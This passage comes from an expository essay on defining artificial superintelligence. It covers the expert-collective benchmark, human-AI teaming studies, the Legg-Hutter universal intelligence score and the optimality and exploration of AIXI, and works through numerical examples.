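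A drawback of freezing the standard is that a system can count as an ASI even though an existing laboratory outperforms it. Suppose that on some broad measure the best group with 2010 technology scores 70, a new system scores 80, and a present-day laboratory with ordinary AI tools scores 90. The new system is an ASI by the frozen standard, but would not be by one that moved with technology. Under a moving standard, however, two forecasters who named different years for the arrival of ASI would be predicting different events. Genewein and colleagues want to describe a path from AGI to ASI, and a fixed end point is more useful for that purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will overtake the laboratories of its own day needs the moving standard.

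The conditions restrict the humans' tools but not the machine's. A machine that designs drugs using today's databases of protein structures has an advantage over the experts of 2010 that does not come from its intelligence. Giving both sides the same data would test ability more fairly, but it would remove some of the protection that the cut-off provides.

### How much work the machine has to match

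A full-time job is roughly 2,000 hours a year. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts work 30,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 600 million hours over ten years. A machine that is ten times as fast has one year, or 8,760 hours, to produce something better, so each hour it must replace about 68,500 hours of expert work. Both amounts of expert work change in proportion to the size of the group.

| Experts | Hours of work in ten years | Expert hours to match in each hour of one year |
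|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 million | 6,800 |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 22,800 |
| 30,000 | 600 million | 68,500 |
| 90,000 | 1.8 billion | 205,500 |

"Tens of thousands" could mean anything from 10,000 to 90,000, a ninefold range. If a copy of a model worked exactly as fast and as well as one expert, without breaks, the owner would need about 23,000 copies for 10,000 experts and 206,000 for 90,000. The row for 3,000 experts fits the looser wording in the report's summary.

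These hours measure effort, but the definition compares results. A system that found the answer to a problem immediately would beat the experts after a few minutes of work. The calculation is most informative about a machine that is no cleverer than the experts and can beat them only by doing more work.

Real projects give some idea of the scale. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was among the largest software projects of its time, but it took 10 million hours, a sixtieth of the work of 30,000 experts over ten years. NASA estimates that about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme at its peak in the mid-1960s, which comes to 800 million hours in one year.

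Most of those people, such as the machinists, the typists and the seamstresses who sewed the spacesuits, were not experts in the relevant sense. If one in ten was, Apollo had about 40,000 experts at its peak, well within the range that Genewein and colleagues have in mind. To count as an ASI at this kind of engineering, a machine would have to do something like planning and designing the moon landings, but better and in about a year.

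It could not also build the rockets and fly them in a year, however clever it was. Suppose a fraction w of a ten-year project is waiting that thinking cannot shorten. A machine that thinks infinitely fast still needs 10w years, so it can be at most 1/w times as fast as the humans, and a tenfold speedup is possible only if w is 0.1 or less. For a ten-year cancer drug project whose trial must measure five-year survival, w is at least 0.5, so no machine could be more than twice as fast. Genewein and colleagues themselves list real time among the fundamental limits on ASI, for experiments on living organisms, economies and other systems that nobody can simulate precisely enough. Their tenfold margin therefore makes sense for the thinking in a project, but would be impossible to achieve for many projects as a whole.

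For purely digital work the margin looks modest. In one example given of what AI can already do, it translated Bun, a software tool with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer who produces 50 finished lines a day and works 250 days a year would need 40 years to do the same job. A team of 40 would need a year, at least 26 times as long as the AI took. Speed is probably the condition that machines will meet first.

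### Why the group may choose its own size

The expert collective may rely on its best member alone or on a team of any size up to the limit, because adding people can make a group perform worse.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding voters can make a majority more or less reliable. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of three voters is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. A larger electorate is therefore more likely to get a question wrong when the obvious answer is wrong and only a few specialists know that.

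In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a world team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who had a day to vote on each move. Four young players suggested moves, and one of them, Irina Krush, worked with other analysts on the team's online forum. The game lasted 62 moves and four months, and Kasparov said he had put more effort into it than into any other game in his career. Although the team lost, it played far better than its typical member could have.

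Magnus Carlsen had less success in 2025, when more than 143,000 people held him to a draw in 32 moves on Chess.com. They played a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, much as Good had suggested for testing computers. But a year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site. Three games cannot show how much the size of the crowd mattered. The rules of the Carlsen game forbade chess engines, but nobody could check that everyone obeyed, and amateurs in 2025 had learned from engines that did not exist in 1999. None of the three crowds was well coordinated either, whereas an ideal group would have found its strongest players and let them decide.

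In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a series of tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and in the first of two studies a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in their scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and when they took more equal turns in conversation.

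Other psychologists have disputed both results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three similar studies for *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) and found that individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Also in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from earlier experiments and concluded that the evidence for a single factor was weak. Christoph Riedl, working with Woolley and others, then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They found the factor again, and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills.

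This dispute affects how high the bar for ASI is. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group's results depend mainly on who is in it, so one could estimate the bar from the ability of the "experts" in the definition. If Woolley and Riedl are right, the bar depends mainly on how "well-coordinated" the group is, and two groups with the same experts could set very different bars. Pooled results from 22 studies support the second view better, but all of these groups were tiny, and most worked together for a few hours at most.

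Scientific teams stay together longer. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects for *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They used a disruption score that depends on what later authors cite. For a given paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its bibliography, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only works in its bibliography. The score is

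D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

D is close to 1 when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on, which means the paper has disrupted its field. It is close to −1 when they cite the paper together with its predecessors, which means the paper has developed existing ideas. With a = 10, b = 5 and c = 5, D is 0.25. Wu and his co-authors found that D fell steadily as teams grew. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small ones drew on older and less familiar ideas. The same scientists also produced more disruptive work when they moved to smaller teams.

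Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli questioned the score in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025) because bibliographies have grown longer over the years, which lowers D regardless of a paper's content. In their analysis, team size had very little effect, and beyond about eight authors, larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Even if the original finding is right, breaking up a field's large teams would not necessarily lead to more discoveries, because some discoveries need them. The discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, relied on two collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each to run the detectors. The two studies support letting the imaginary group choose its size for each task, since a definition that forced all 30,000 experts to work together on a new theory might set a lower bar than one good theorist would.

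### Whether ideal coordination is a fair standard

Brooks explained that large projects fall behind because the number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30,000 experts form about 450 million. If each pair talked for one hour during the ten years, the conversations would take 900 million hours of the experts' time, 1.5 times the hours they have available.

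Large organisations cope with their size through hierarchy. If each manager has ten subordinates, 30,000 people need five levels below the chief, and a discovery at the bottom must pass through four people to reach the top. Any of them may misunderstand or drop it. Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives to need fewer levels, because a machine in charge could, fairly literally, talk to every employee. More copies may not produce better ideas, however. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with harder problems.

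Every real organisation of 30,000 people loses something to poor coordination, so the definition has to state how well the imaginary group coordinates. At one extreme, every expert would instantly know anything useful that a colleague had learned. A machine that failed to beat this telepathic group might still outperform every organisation in history. At the other extreme, the group would have the rivalries and wasted meetings of an average large company, and a machine could beat it because it was badly managed. Suppose the average company would score 40 on some task, the best-run organisation on record 60 and the telepathic group 85. A machine that scores 75 would be an ASI if compared with either of the real organisations, but not if compared with the telepathic group.

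The middle reading seems best. It excludes the effects of bad management but keeps the limits of human speech and attention, which are part of what makes people human. An examiner can also consult the records of projects such as Apollo. However, the wording leans towards a higher standard, since the footnote defining "collective" refers to the best that a group "can hypothetically achieve".

That phrase also raises a question about luck. Suppose the same ten-year project were run many times, and the experts solved the problem in three runs out of ten. The best they can achieve is to solve it, but their average result is much worse. A machine that solved it in six runs out of ten would outperform the typical group but still fall short of the best possible run. The main definition requires a machine to outperform such groups "reliably", which suggests comparing success rates, and six out of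 ten would then be enough. If the standard were the luckiest run, the machine would have to succeed every time on any problem that people had even a slight chance of solving.

### The human-obsolescence test

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system that does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans, as measured by its general intelligence score. This definition, which they call "human obsolescence", needs no hypothetical opponent. Suppose that on some measure the experts score 70, the system scores 90, and the two together score 97. The system has beaten the experts, but it is not an ASI by this test because they still add seven points to its score.

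A system that passes this test is at least as good as the human group. A well-run partnership can always let one partner do all the work, so it never scores lower than either partner alone. If the humans add nothing, the partnership's score equals the system's, so the system's score is at least as high as the humans'. A system can be at least as good as the humans and still fail the test, as the example of 90 and 70 shows. It can also pass without being better than them. At noughts and crosses, a machine and a group of experts would both play perfectly, so neither could improve on the other.

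The test has two advantages over the expert collective. It needs no cut-off year, because the humans may use any tools they like, including the system itself. And at least on small tasks, an experimenter can run the system with and without human help and compare the results, instead of guessing what 30,000 people would have done in a decade.

One of the report's two reasons for preferring the expert collective is that the obsolescence test sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher if people with AI can keep improving on what the AI does alone. This is a good reason in a report about the transition to ASI, which has to define where superintelligence begins. Someone interested in when people will stop contributing to science might prefer the obsolescence test, which would be met later.

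The other reason is that the name wrongly suggests humans would be obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a system, the report argues, it would still take people to get results from it that people find useful and worthwhile. This also causes trouble for the measurement. Suppose an ASI designs a public park. It may need no help with drainage or planting, but it will probably produce a better park if it asks the residents what they want. If their answers count as human help, no system can pass at tasks whose success depends on people's wishes, but a system could pass if the answers count as information about the world, like a soil sample. The test would need a rule for how to count them, and the report does not supply one.

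### What happens when people work with machines

Chess shows that a machine can beat the best individual years before it can beat people working with machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Eight years later, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Kasparov recalled in his 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who beat grandmasters with more powerful equipment because they were better at choosing what their programs should examine.

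In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared chess tournaments with and without engines, and found that ability at ordinary chess no longer explained who won when players could use engines. Engines have since become so strong that a person has little to add. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. Draws make any remaining human contribution hard to measure, because a player who improves on the engine's move usually still gets only half a point.

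Outside games, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to choose between options. There were signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

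Two of the experiments show the pattern. When sorting pictures of birds into species, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. People seem to have known when to overrule the AI on the bird pictures, where they were more accurate than it was, but they overruled it at the wrong times on the hotel reviews, where they were less accurate.

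The program in the hotel study did better without people than with them, but this does not show that people had become obsolete. Its score of 73 per cent was mediocre, and a specialist in online fraud might well have raised it. The argument that a partnership never does worse than either partner assumes a well-run partnership, and an experiment with ordinary volunteers does not provide one. To pass the test, a system must leave people nothing to add even when they work with it in the best possible way, which is much harder to establish than that some volunteers added nothing.

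Newer medical trials have the same limitation. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors difficult patient-care decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. The difference between doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone was about one point, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the doctors may have added something that the trial was too small to detect.

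Members of the public did much worse with the same kind of help. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The language models, given the full scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. Many of the people using the models left out important symptoms or did not follow the model's suggestions. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions might close much of the gap.

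These trials pair one person with a machine for minutes or hours. The obsolescence test calls for a large group, and on the scale of the expert collective that group would have ten years. Even if one doctor adds nothing to a machine's diagnosis, the medical profession may add a great deal over a decade by running clinical trials that show which of the machine's recommendations were wrong.

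## Scoring an agent over all computable tasks

The expert collective and the human-obsolescence test both measure a machine against people, so someone has to choose the people and the tools they use. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score that doesn't require a comparison with people. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted an absolute number because an IQ score only ranks a person within a population, and a machine could be far off the end of that scale. An absolute number requires a measure of success in a single environment and a rule for how much each environment counts.

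### Success in a single environment

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, guessing two heads is right 64 per cent of the time and guessing one head only 32 per cent. A policy that counts the heads and adjusts its guess will do well with either pair of coins, unlike a policy that always guesses one head.

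When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose a quick agent earns 0.9 in every round from the start, while an experimenter averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it tries things out, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the experimenter has 36. Their totals are equal after 640 rounds, and the experimenter leads from then on.

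The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. If each round of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 when it is a hundred rounds away. An agent that discounts at this rate hardly plans beyond 20 rounds, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter therefore use no discount rate and allow only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. A version of the coin game that meets this condition gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head has an expected total of 0.5. The environment's reward schedule now determines how much early success matters.

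### Kolmogorov complexity

Computable environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a chosen reference machine.

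A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The first trillion digits of pi also have low complexity, even though they look patternless, because a short program can calculate them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be produced by such a program.

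The complexity of an environment is, in the same way, the length of the shortest description of how it responds and what it rewards. Complexity differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but easy. A perfect Go opponent, by contrast, needs only a short program that tries every possible continuation of the game. No real computer could finish running that program, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time, so playing Go against a perfect opponent counts as a fairly simple environment.

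### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

Favouring simple environments is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. Both rules fit the evidence equally well, so the only reason to prefer 10 is that its rule is simpler.

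The universal prior expresses this preference by giving a hypothesis with complexity K a starting weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. If the shortest program for the doubling rule were 20 bits long and the shortest for the longer formula were 50, the doubling rule would start with about a billion times (2^30) as much weight. The weight 2^(−K) is also the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can produce at most one of them, and the weights add up to at most 1.

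The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff used such weights in 1964 in a general method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. The method starts with every computable hypothesis, discards those the evidence contradicts, and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining hypotheses' predictions.

A simple example has three hypotheses about a sequence of ones and zeros: it is all ones (weight 1/8), it alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 (weight 1/16), or it repeats the block 1, 1, 1, 0 (weight 1/64). All three predict that the first digit is 1. The all-ones and block hypotheses also predict a 1 in second place. Together they hold 9/13 of the total weight, so the method gives a second 1 a probability of about 69 per cent. If a 1 appears, the alternating hypothesis is ruled out. After three ones, the probability of a fourth is 8/9, or about 89 per cent. If the fourth digit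 is 0 instead, only the block hypothesis remains, although it started with the least weight.

The full method also includes hypotheses that involve chance, such as a biased coin. Evidence rarely rules these out completely, so the method uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis.

The method learns quickly when the true rule is simple. Suppose all the hypotheses are deterministic and the predictor always makes the prediction backed by most of the remaining weight. Each mistake then eliminates hypotheses holding at least half of that weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true rule's weight, 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a bound of this kind for Solomonoff's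 full method.

### The Legg-Hutter score

The score combines the two ingredients, success in each environment and the weight of that environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent's policy, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, averaged over any chance events in the environment and any random choices by the agent. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight under the universal prior. Σ denotes the sum of the weighted rewards over all the environments, and this total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's score.

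The limit of 1 on rewards keeps this sum finite, because no agent can score more than the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. Without a limit, if the nth environment had a weight of 2^(−n) and gave a reward of 2^n, each environment would add 1 to the score and the total would be infinite. Two very different agents could both score infinity, and the scores would not show which was better. Making the weights shrink faster does not help. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that if a computable measure of value has no upper or lower limit, its average over all computable hypotheses does not converge. His proof requires only that the weights stay above some positive computable function. Short programs can produce very large numbers, and the largest number available from programs up to a given length grows faster than any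 computable function. There are therefore always some hypotheses whose values are too large for their small weights to offset. A follow-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to agents that act as well as observe.

A shortened list of three environments shows how the score treats breadth. In this example, environments A, B and C have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

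| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/2) | Reward in B (weight 1/4) | Reward in C (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Better generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The specialist beats the generalist, despite earning nothing in two of the three environments, because A has more than half of the total weight. If further environments are added with weights of 1/16, 1/32 and so on, the specialist's score stays at 0.5, while the generalist's rises towards 0.5 and reaches it only in the limit. The better generalist would lose to the specialist on A alone (0.3 against 0.5) and on A and B together (0.45 against 0.5), but it wins once C is included, and its score rises towards 0.6 as the list grows. A longer list therefore favours breadth, but a generalist overtakes the specialist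 only if it performs well enough across the environments.

How well a generalist must perform to outscore a specialist depends on the weight of the specialist's environment. An agent that succeeds in only one environment cannot score more than that environment's weight. If no environment on a list had more than 1 per cent of the total weight, a generalist that earned more than 0.01 in every environment would outscore every such specialist.

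Legg and Hutter apply this reasoning to the chess computer Deep Blue. If the shortest program for chess and its opponent were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. They rank Deep Blue below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner is useless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

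Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a more specialised learning method, such as today's large neural networks, may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. They say AIXI is certain to overtake it eventually as the set broadens towards all computable tasks, provided both have the same training data.

No agent could achieve the table's perfect score on the full list of tasks. Leike and Hutter point out that one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another always gives the maximum, so every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises its reward, not one that acts at random, and minimising reward takes as much skill as maximising it.

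### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest version in one line, for an agent that acts in rounds 1 to m and has reached round k. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W,

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

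The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the braces show what each step ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the end. U is the reference machine. Given a program q and a list of actions, it computes the observations and rewards that would follow, so each program is a hypothesis about the environment. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and W is the sum of the weights of all the programs that would produce one particular history, from the first round to the last. AIXI learns because a program whose output conflicts with what has already happened adds nothing to W.

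The sum rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come in that history. Earlier rewards do not appear because no choice can change them. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return in a given round, and each max picks the best action for that round. The two alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. The argmax selects the action with the highest expected total, and AIXI takes it. In the next round, AIXI repeats the calculation with one more observation and reward in its history.

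If the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, and it earns rewards only for correct predictions, it has nothing to plan. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that AIXI then reduces to Solomonoff's predictor.

Some programs stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The usual definition counts no reward after that point, as if the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with an environment that offers a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is an even chance that the output stops before the reward arrives. If each round counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky one has a value of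 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to equate the end of a program's output with death, and they suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They prove that both interpretations give the same value when the goal is to collect rewards. They also extend AIXI to other goals, for which the two interpretations can give different values.

### Exploration

An agent that does not know its environment has to decide when to try something new. Many learning programs receive a bonus for novelty or sometimes act at random. AIXI needs neither, because its plans already include the value of what it will find out.

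A machine has two levers. The left one always pays 0.5. The right one either pays 1 every time, which the agent thinks has a probability of 1/4, or never pays anything. With one pull remaining, the left lever is better, since the right one is worth only 0.25 on average. With m pulls remaining, pulling left every time earns 0.5m. The agent could instead try the right lever once to learn whether it pays, then stay with it if it does and return to the left if it does not. That plan earns m with probability 1/4 and 0.5(m − 1) with probability 3/4, an average of 0.625m − 0.375, which is better than 0.5m whenever m is greater than 3. AIXI would therefore try the right lever if it had at least four pulls left.

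If the probability that the right lever pays were only 1 per cent, AIXI would need at least 100 pulls to make trying it worthwhile. With fewer, it would never pull the right lever and so never find out if it was wrong. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, explains that they eventually settle for their current policy because further exploration no longer seems worth doing. A mistaken starting belief can last for ever because, as Leike and Hutter add, AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of actions it never takes.

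Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would nevertheless end up acting optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this turned out to be false, because some priors prevent it. One remedy is to add deliberate exploration. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an exploring agent that has to take actions it expects to have extremely bad results. An agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal, so it is not obvious that AIXI explores too little.

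### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent can expect a higher total reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI therefore has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, as long as the score and the agent use the same reference machine and the same weighting of rewards over time. Another agent may still get more reward in a particular environment.

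Suppose that environments A and B look identical until the agent chooses between two doors, and that it can choose only once. In A, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0, while in B the rewards are reversed. With weights of 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B, AIXI goes left because this adds 0.5 to its score, while going right would add only 0.25. If the environment is B, an agent that always goes right will beat AIXI, and AIXI cannot correct its mistake.

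Legg and Hutter give another example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player keeps the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, and the score measures how well an agent's choices work on average.

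AIXI's place at the top of the scale is not independent evidence that the scale measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that they derived their score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* accepts that one may simply regard AIXI as optimal "by construction". The case for the scale depends on the reasoning that leads to the score, namely that intelligence is success across many environments and that simpler environments should count for more.

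Attempts to prove stronger results have mostly failed. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that no universal agent, including AIXI, can in general eventually do as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. The two doors show why, since AIXI cannot undo choosing the wrong door, whatever it learns afterwards. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Leike and Hutter later pointed out that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments.

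Another claim, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, is true but does not set it apart from other policies, as its average performance under the prior does. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this condition, including one that does nothing. For any policy, some computable environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes everything else, so no other policy can match it everywhere.

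### An organisation as a single agent

The formula for the score does not refer to anything inside the agent, so the agent could be a company or, as Legg and Hutter note, "even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". If the company consists of its staff, buildings and computers, its observations are whatever comes in from outside, such as orders, letters and measurements, and its actions are whatever goes out, such as designs and invoices. Meetings and memos are internal, like signals within a computer chip. The rule that connects the company's observations with its actions is its policy, which has a Legg-Hutter score just as a program's policy does. A million copies of a program, treated as one agent, also have a single policy. The score requires only inputs and outputs, not the goals and picture of the world that List and Pettit required of a group agent.

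A group's score is the average of its members' scores only when the group makes no attempt to coordinate. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, studied the simplest way of combining several agents, which is to choose one by lottery at the start and let it make every decision. They proved that the combined agent's score is the average of its members' scores, weighted by the lottery's probabilities, so it can never score higher than its best member.

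Three specialists who each earn 1 in a different one of the environments A, B and C from the earlier table, and nothing in the other two, score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 individually. If they draw lots with equal chances to decide who acts, the group scores about 0.29, which is worse than its best member. If instead the first observation reveals which environment they are in, and a manager gives the job to the right specialist, the group scores 0.875. Real organisations can gain even more from projects that no member could complete alone.

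The expert collective of Genewein and colleagues does not fit this scheme exactly, because each of its groups is told which problem to solve, whereas an agent with a single policy has to work out which environment it is in. At the two doors, experts who knew they were in A would go left and experts who knew they were in B would go right. Together they would add 0.75 to the score, compared with AIXI's 0.5, but only because they were given information that AIXI did not have. To put the collective on the same scale, one has to imagine a standing organisation that receives the same observations as the machine and decides which of its experts to assign.

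Knowledge acquired beforehand causes a similar mismatch. AIXI starts with no knowledge of our world, and Hutter remarks that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. An engineering firm starts with staff who have had decades of schooling. Genewein and colleagues recommend comparing AIXI with a learning method rather than a trained model, or else giving AIXI the model's training data first. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison with the firm would let AIXI start with whatever the engineers had read and seen.

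The score also ignores how long an agent takes to think. Agent and environment take turns, so a company that deliberates for ten years before each action scores the same as a machine that takes the same actions within a minute. The tenfold speed advantage that Genewein and colleagues expect of an ASI would not affect its score. One could make speed count by fixing the length of a turn at, say, one second and treating doing nothing as an action. The slow company's policy would then be to do nothing for millions of turns while the environment kept changing.

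Human organisations may also not care about the reward. The score measures the reward an agent receives, so a company that ignored the reward signal and pursued its own profits would score badly however able its staff were. Using the score to measure a company's ability therefore assumes that its members want the reward and know they are working for it.

Even a well-motivated person might not score very highly. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like that input. This limitation should affect an organisation less, because experts with the computers of 2010 could run the same algorithms and use them wherever they did better than the staff.

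## Deciding which tasks count and how much

Genewein and colleagues define ASI by virtually all tasks that interest people, and universal AI by all computable tasks. Both definitions include designing a vaccine, but only the second includes predicting the output of an arbitrary 500-bit program. Among computable tasks, predictions of that sort vastly outnumber tasks like vaccine design.

### Whether success on one list carries over to the other

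An agent can have an excellent Legg-Hutter score and still be useless to people. The score halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, and tasks of human interest take many bits to describe because they involve human bodies, languages and markets. If there are a million such tasks and each takes 1,000 bits, about as much as a 125-character message, their combined weight is below 2^(−980). An agent that failed all of them could still come within 2^(−980) of the top score.

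AIXI would not be that agent, because it maximises expected reward even in situations that contribute almost nothing to its score. An agent with a very slightly lower score may do anything in those situations.

The opposite inference, from success on human tasks to success on computable ones, is more plausible. Perfect results on the million human tasks would directly add less than 2^(−980) to the score. But writing learning programs is a task of human interest, so an ASI could write a better one than any team of experts could and use it in unfamiliar environments. A collection of a million specialists that could not learn anything new would have no such program. It would also struggle to remain an ASI for long, because people keep taking up new tasks.

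### Restricting or reweighting the tasks

Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the score to tasks of "current and future human interest" for anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad. A hard limit would give all other tasks a weight of zero, while a soft limit would only reduce their weights.

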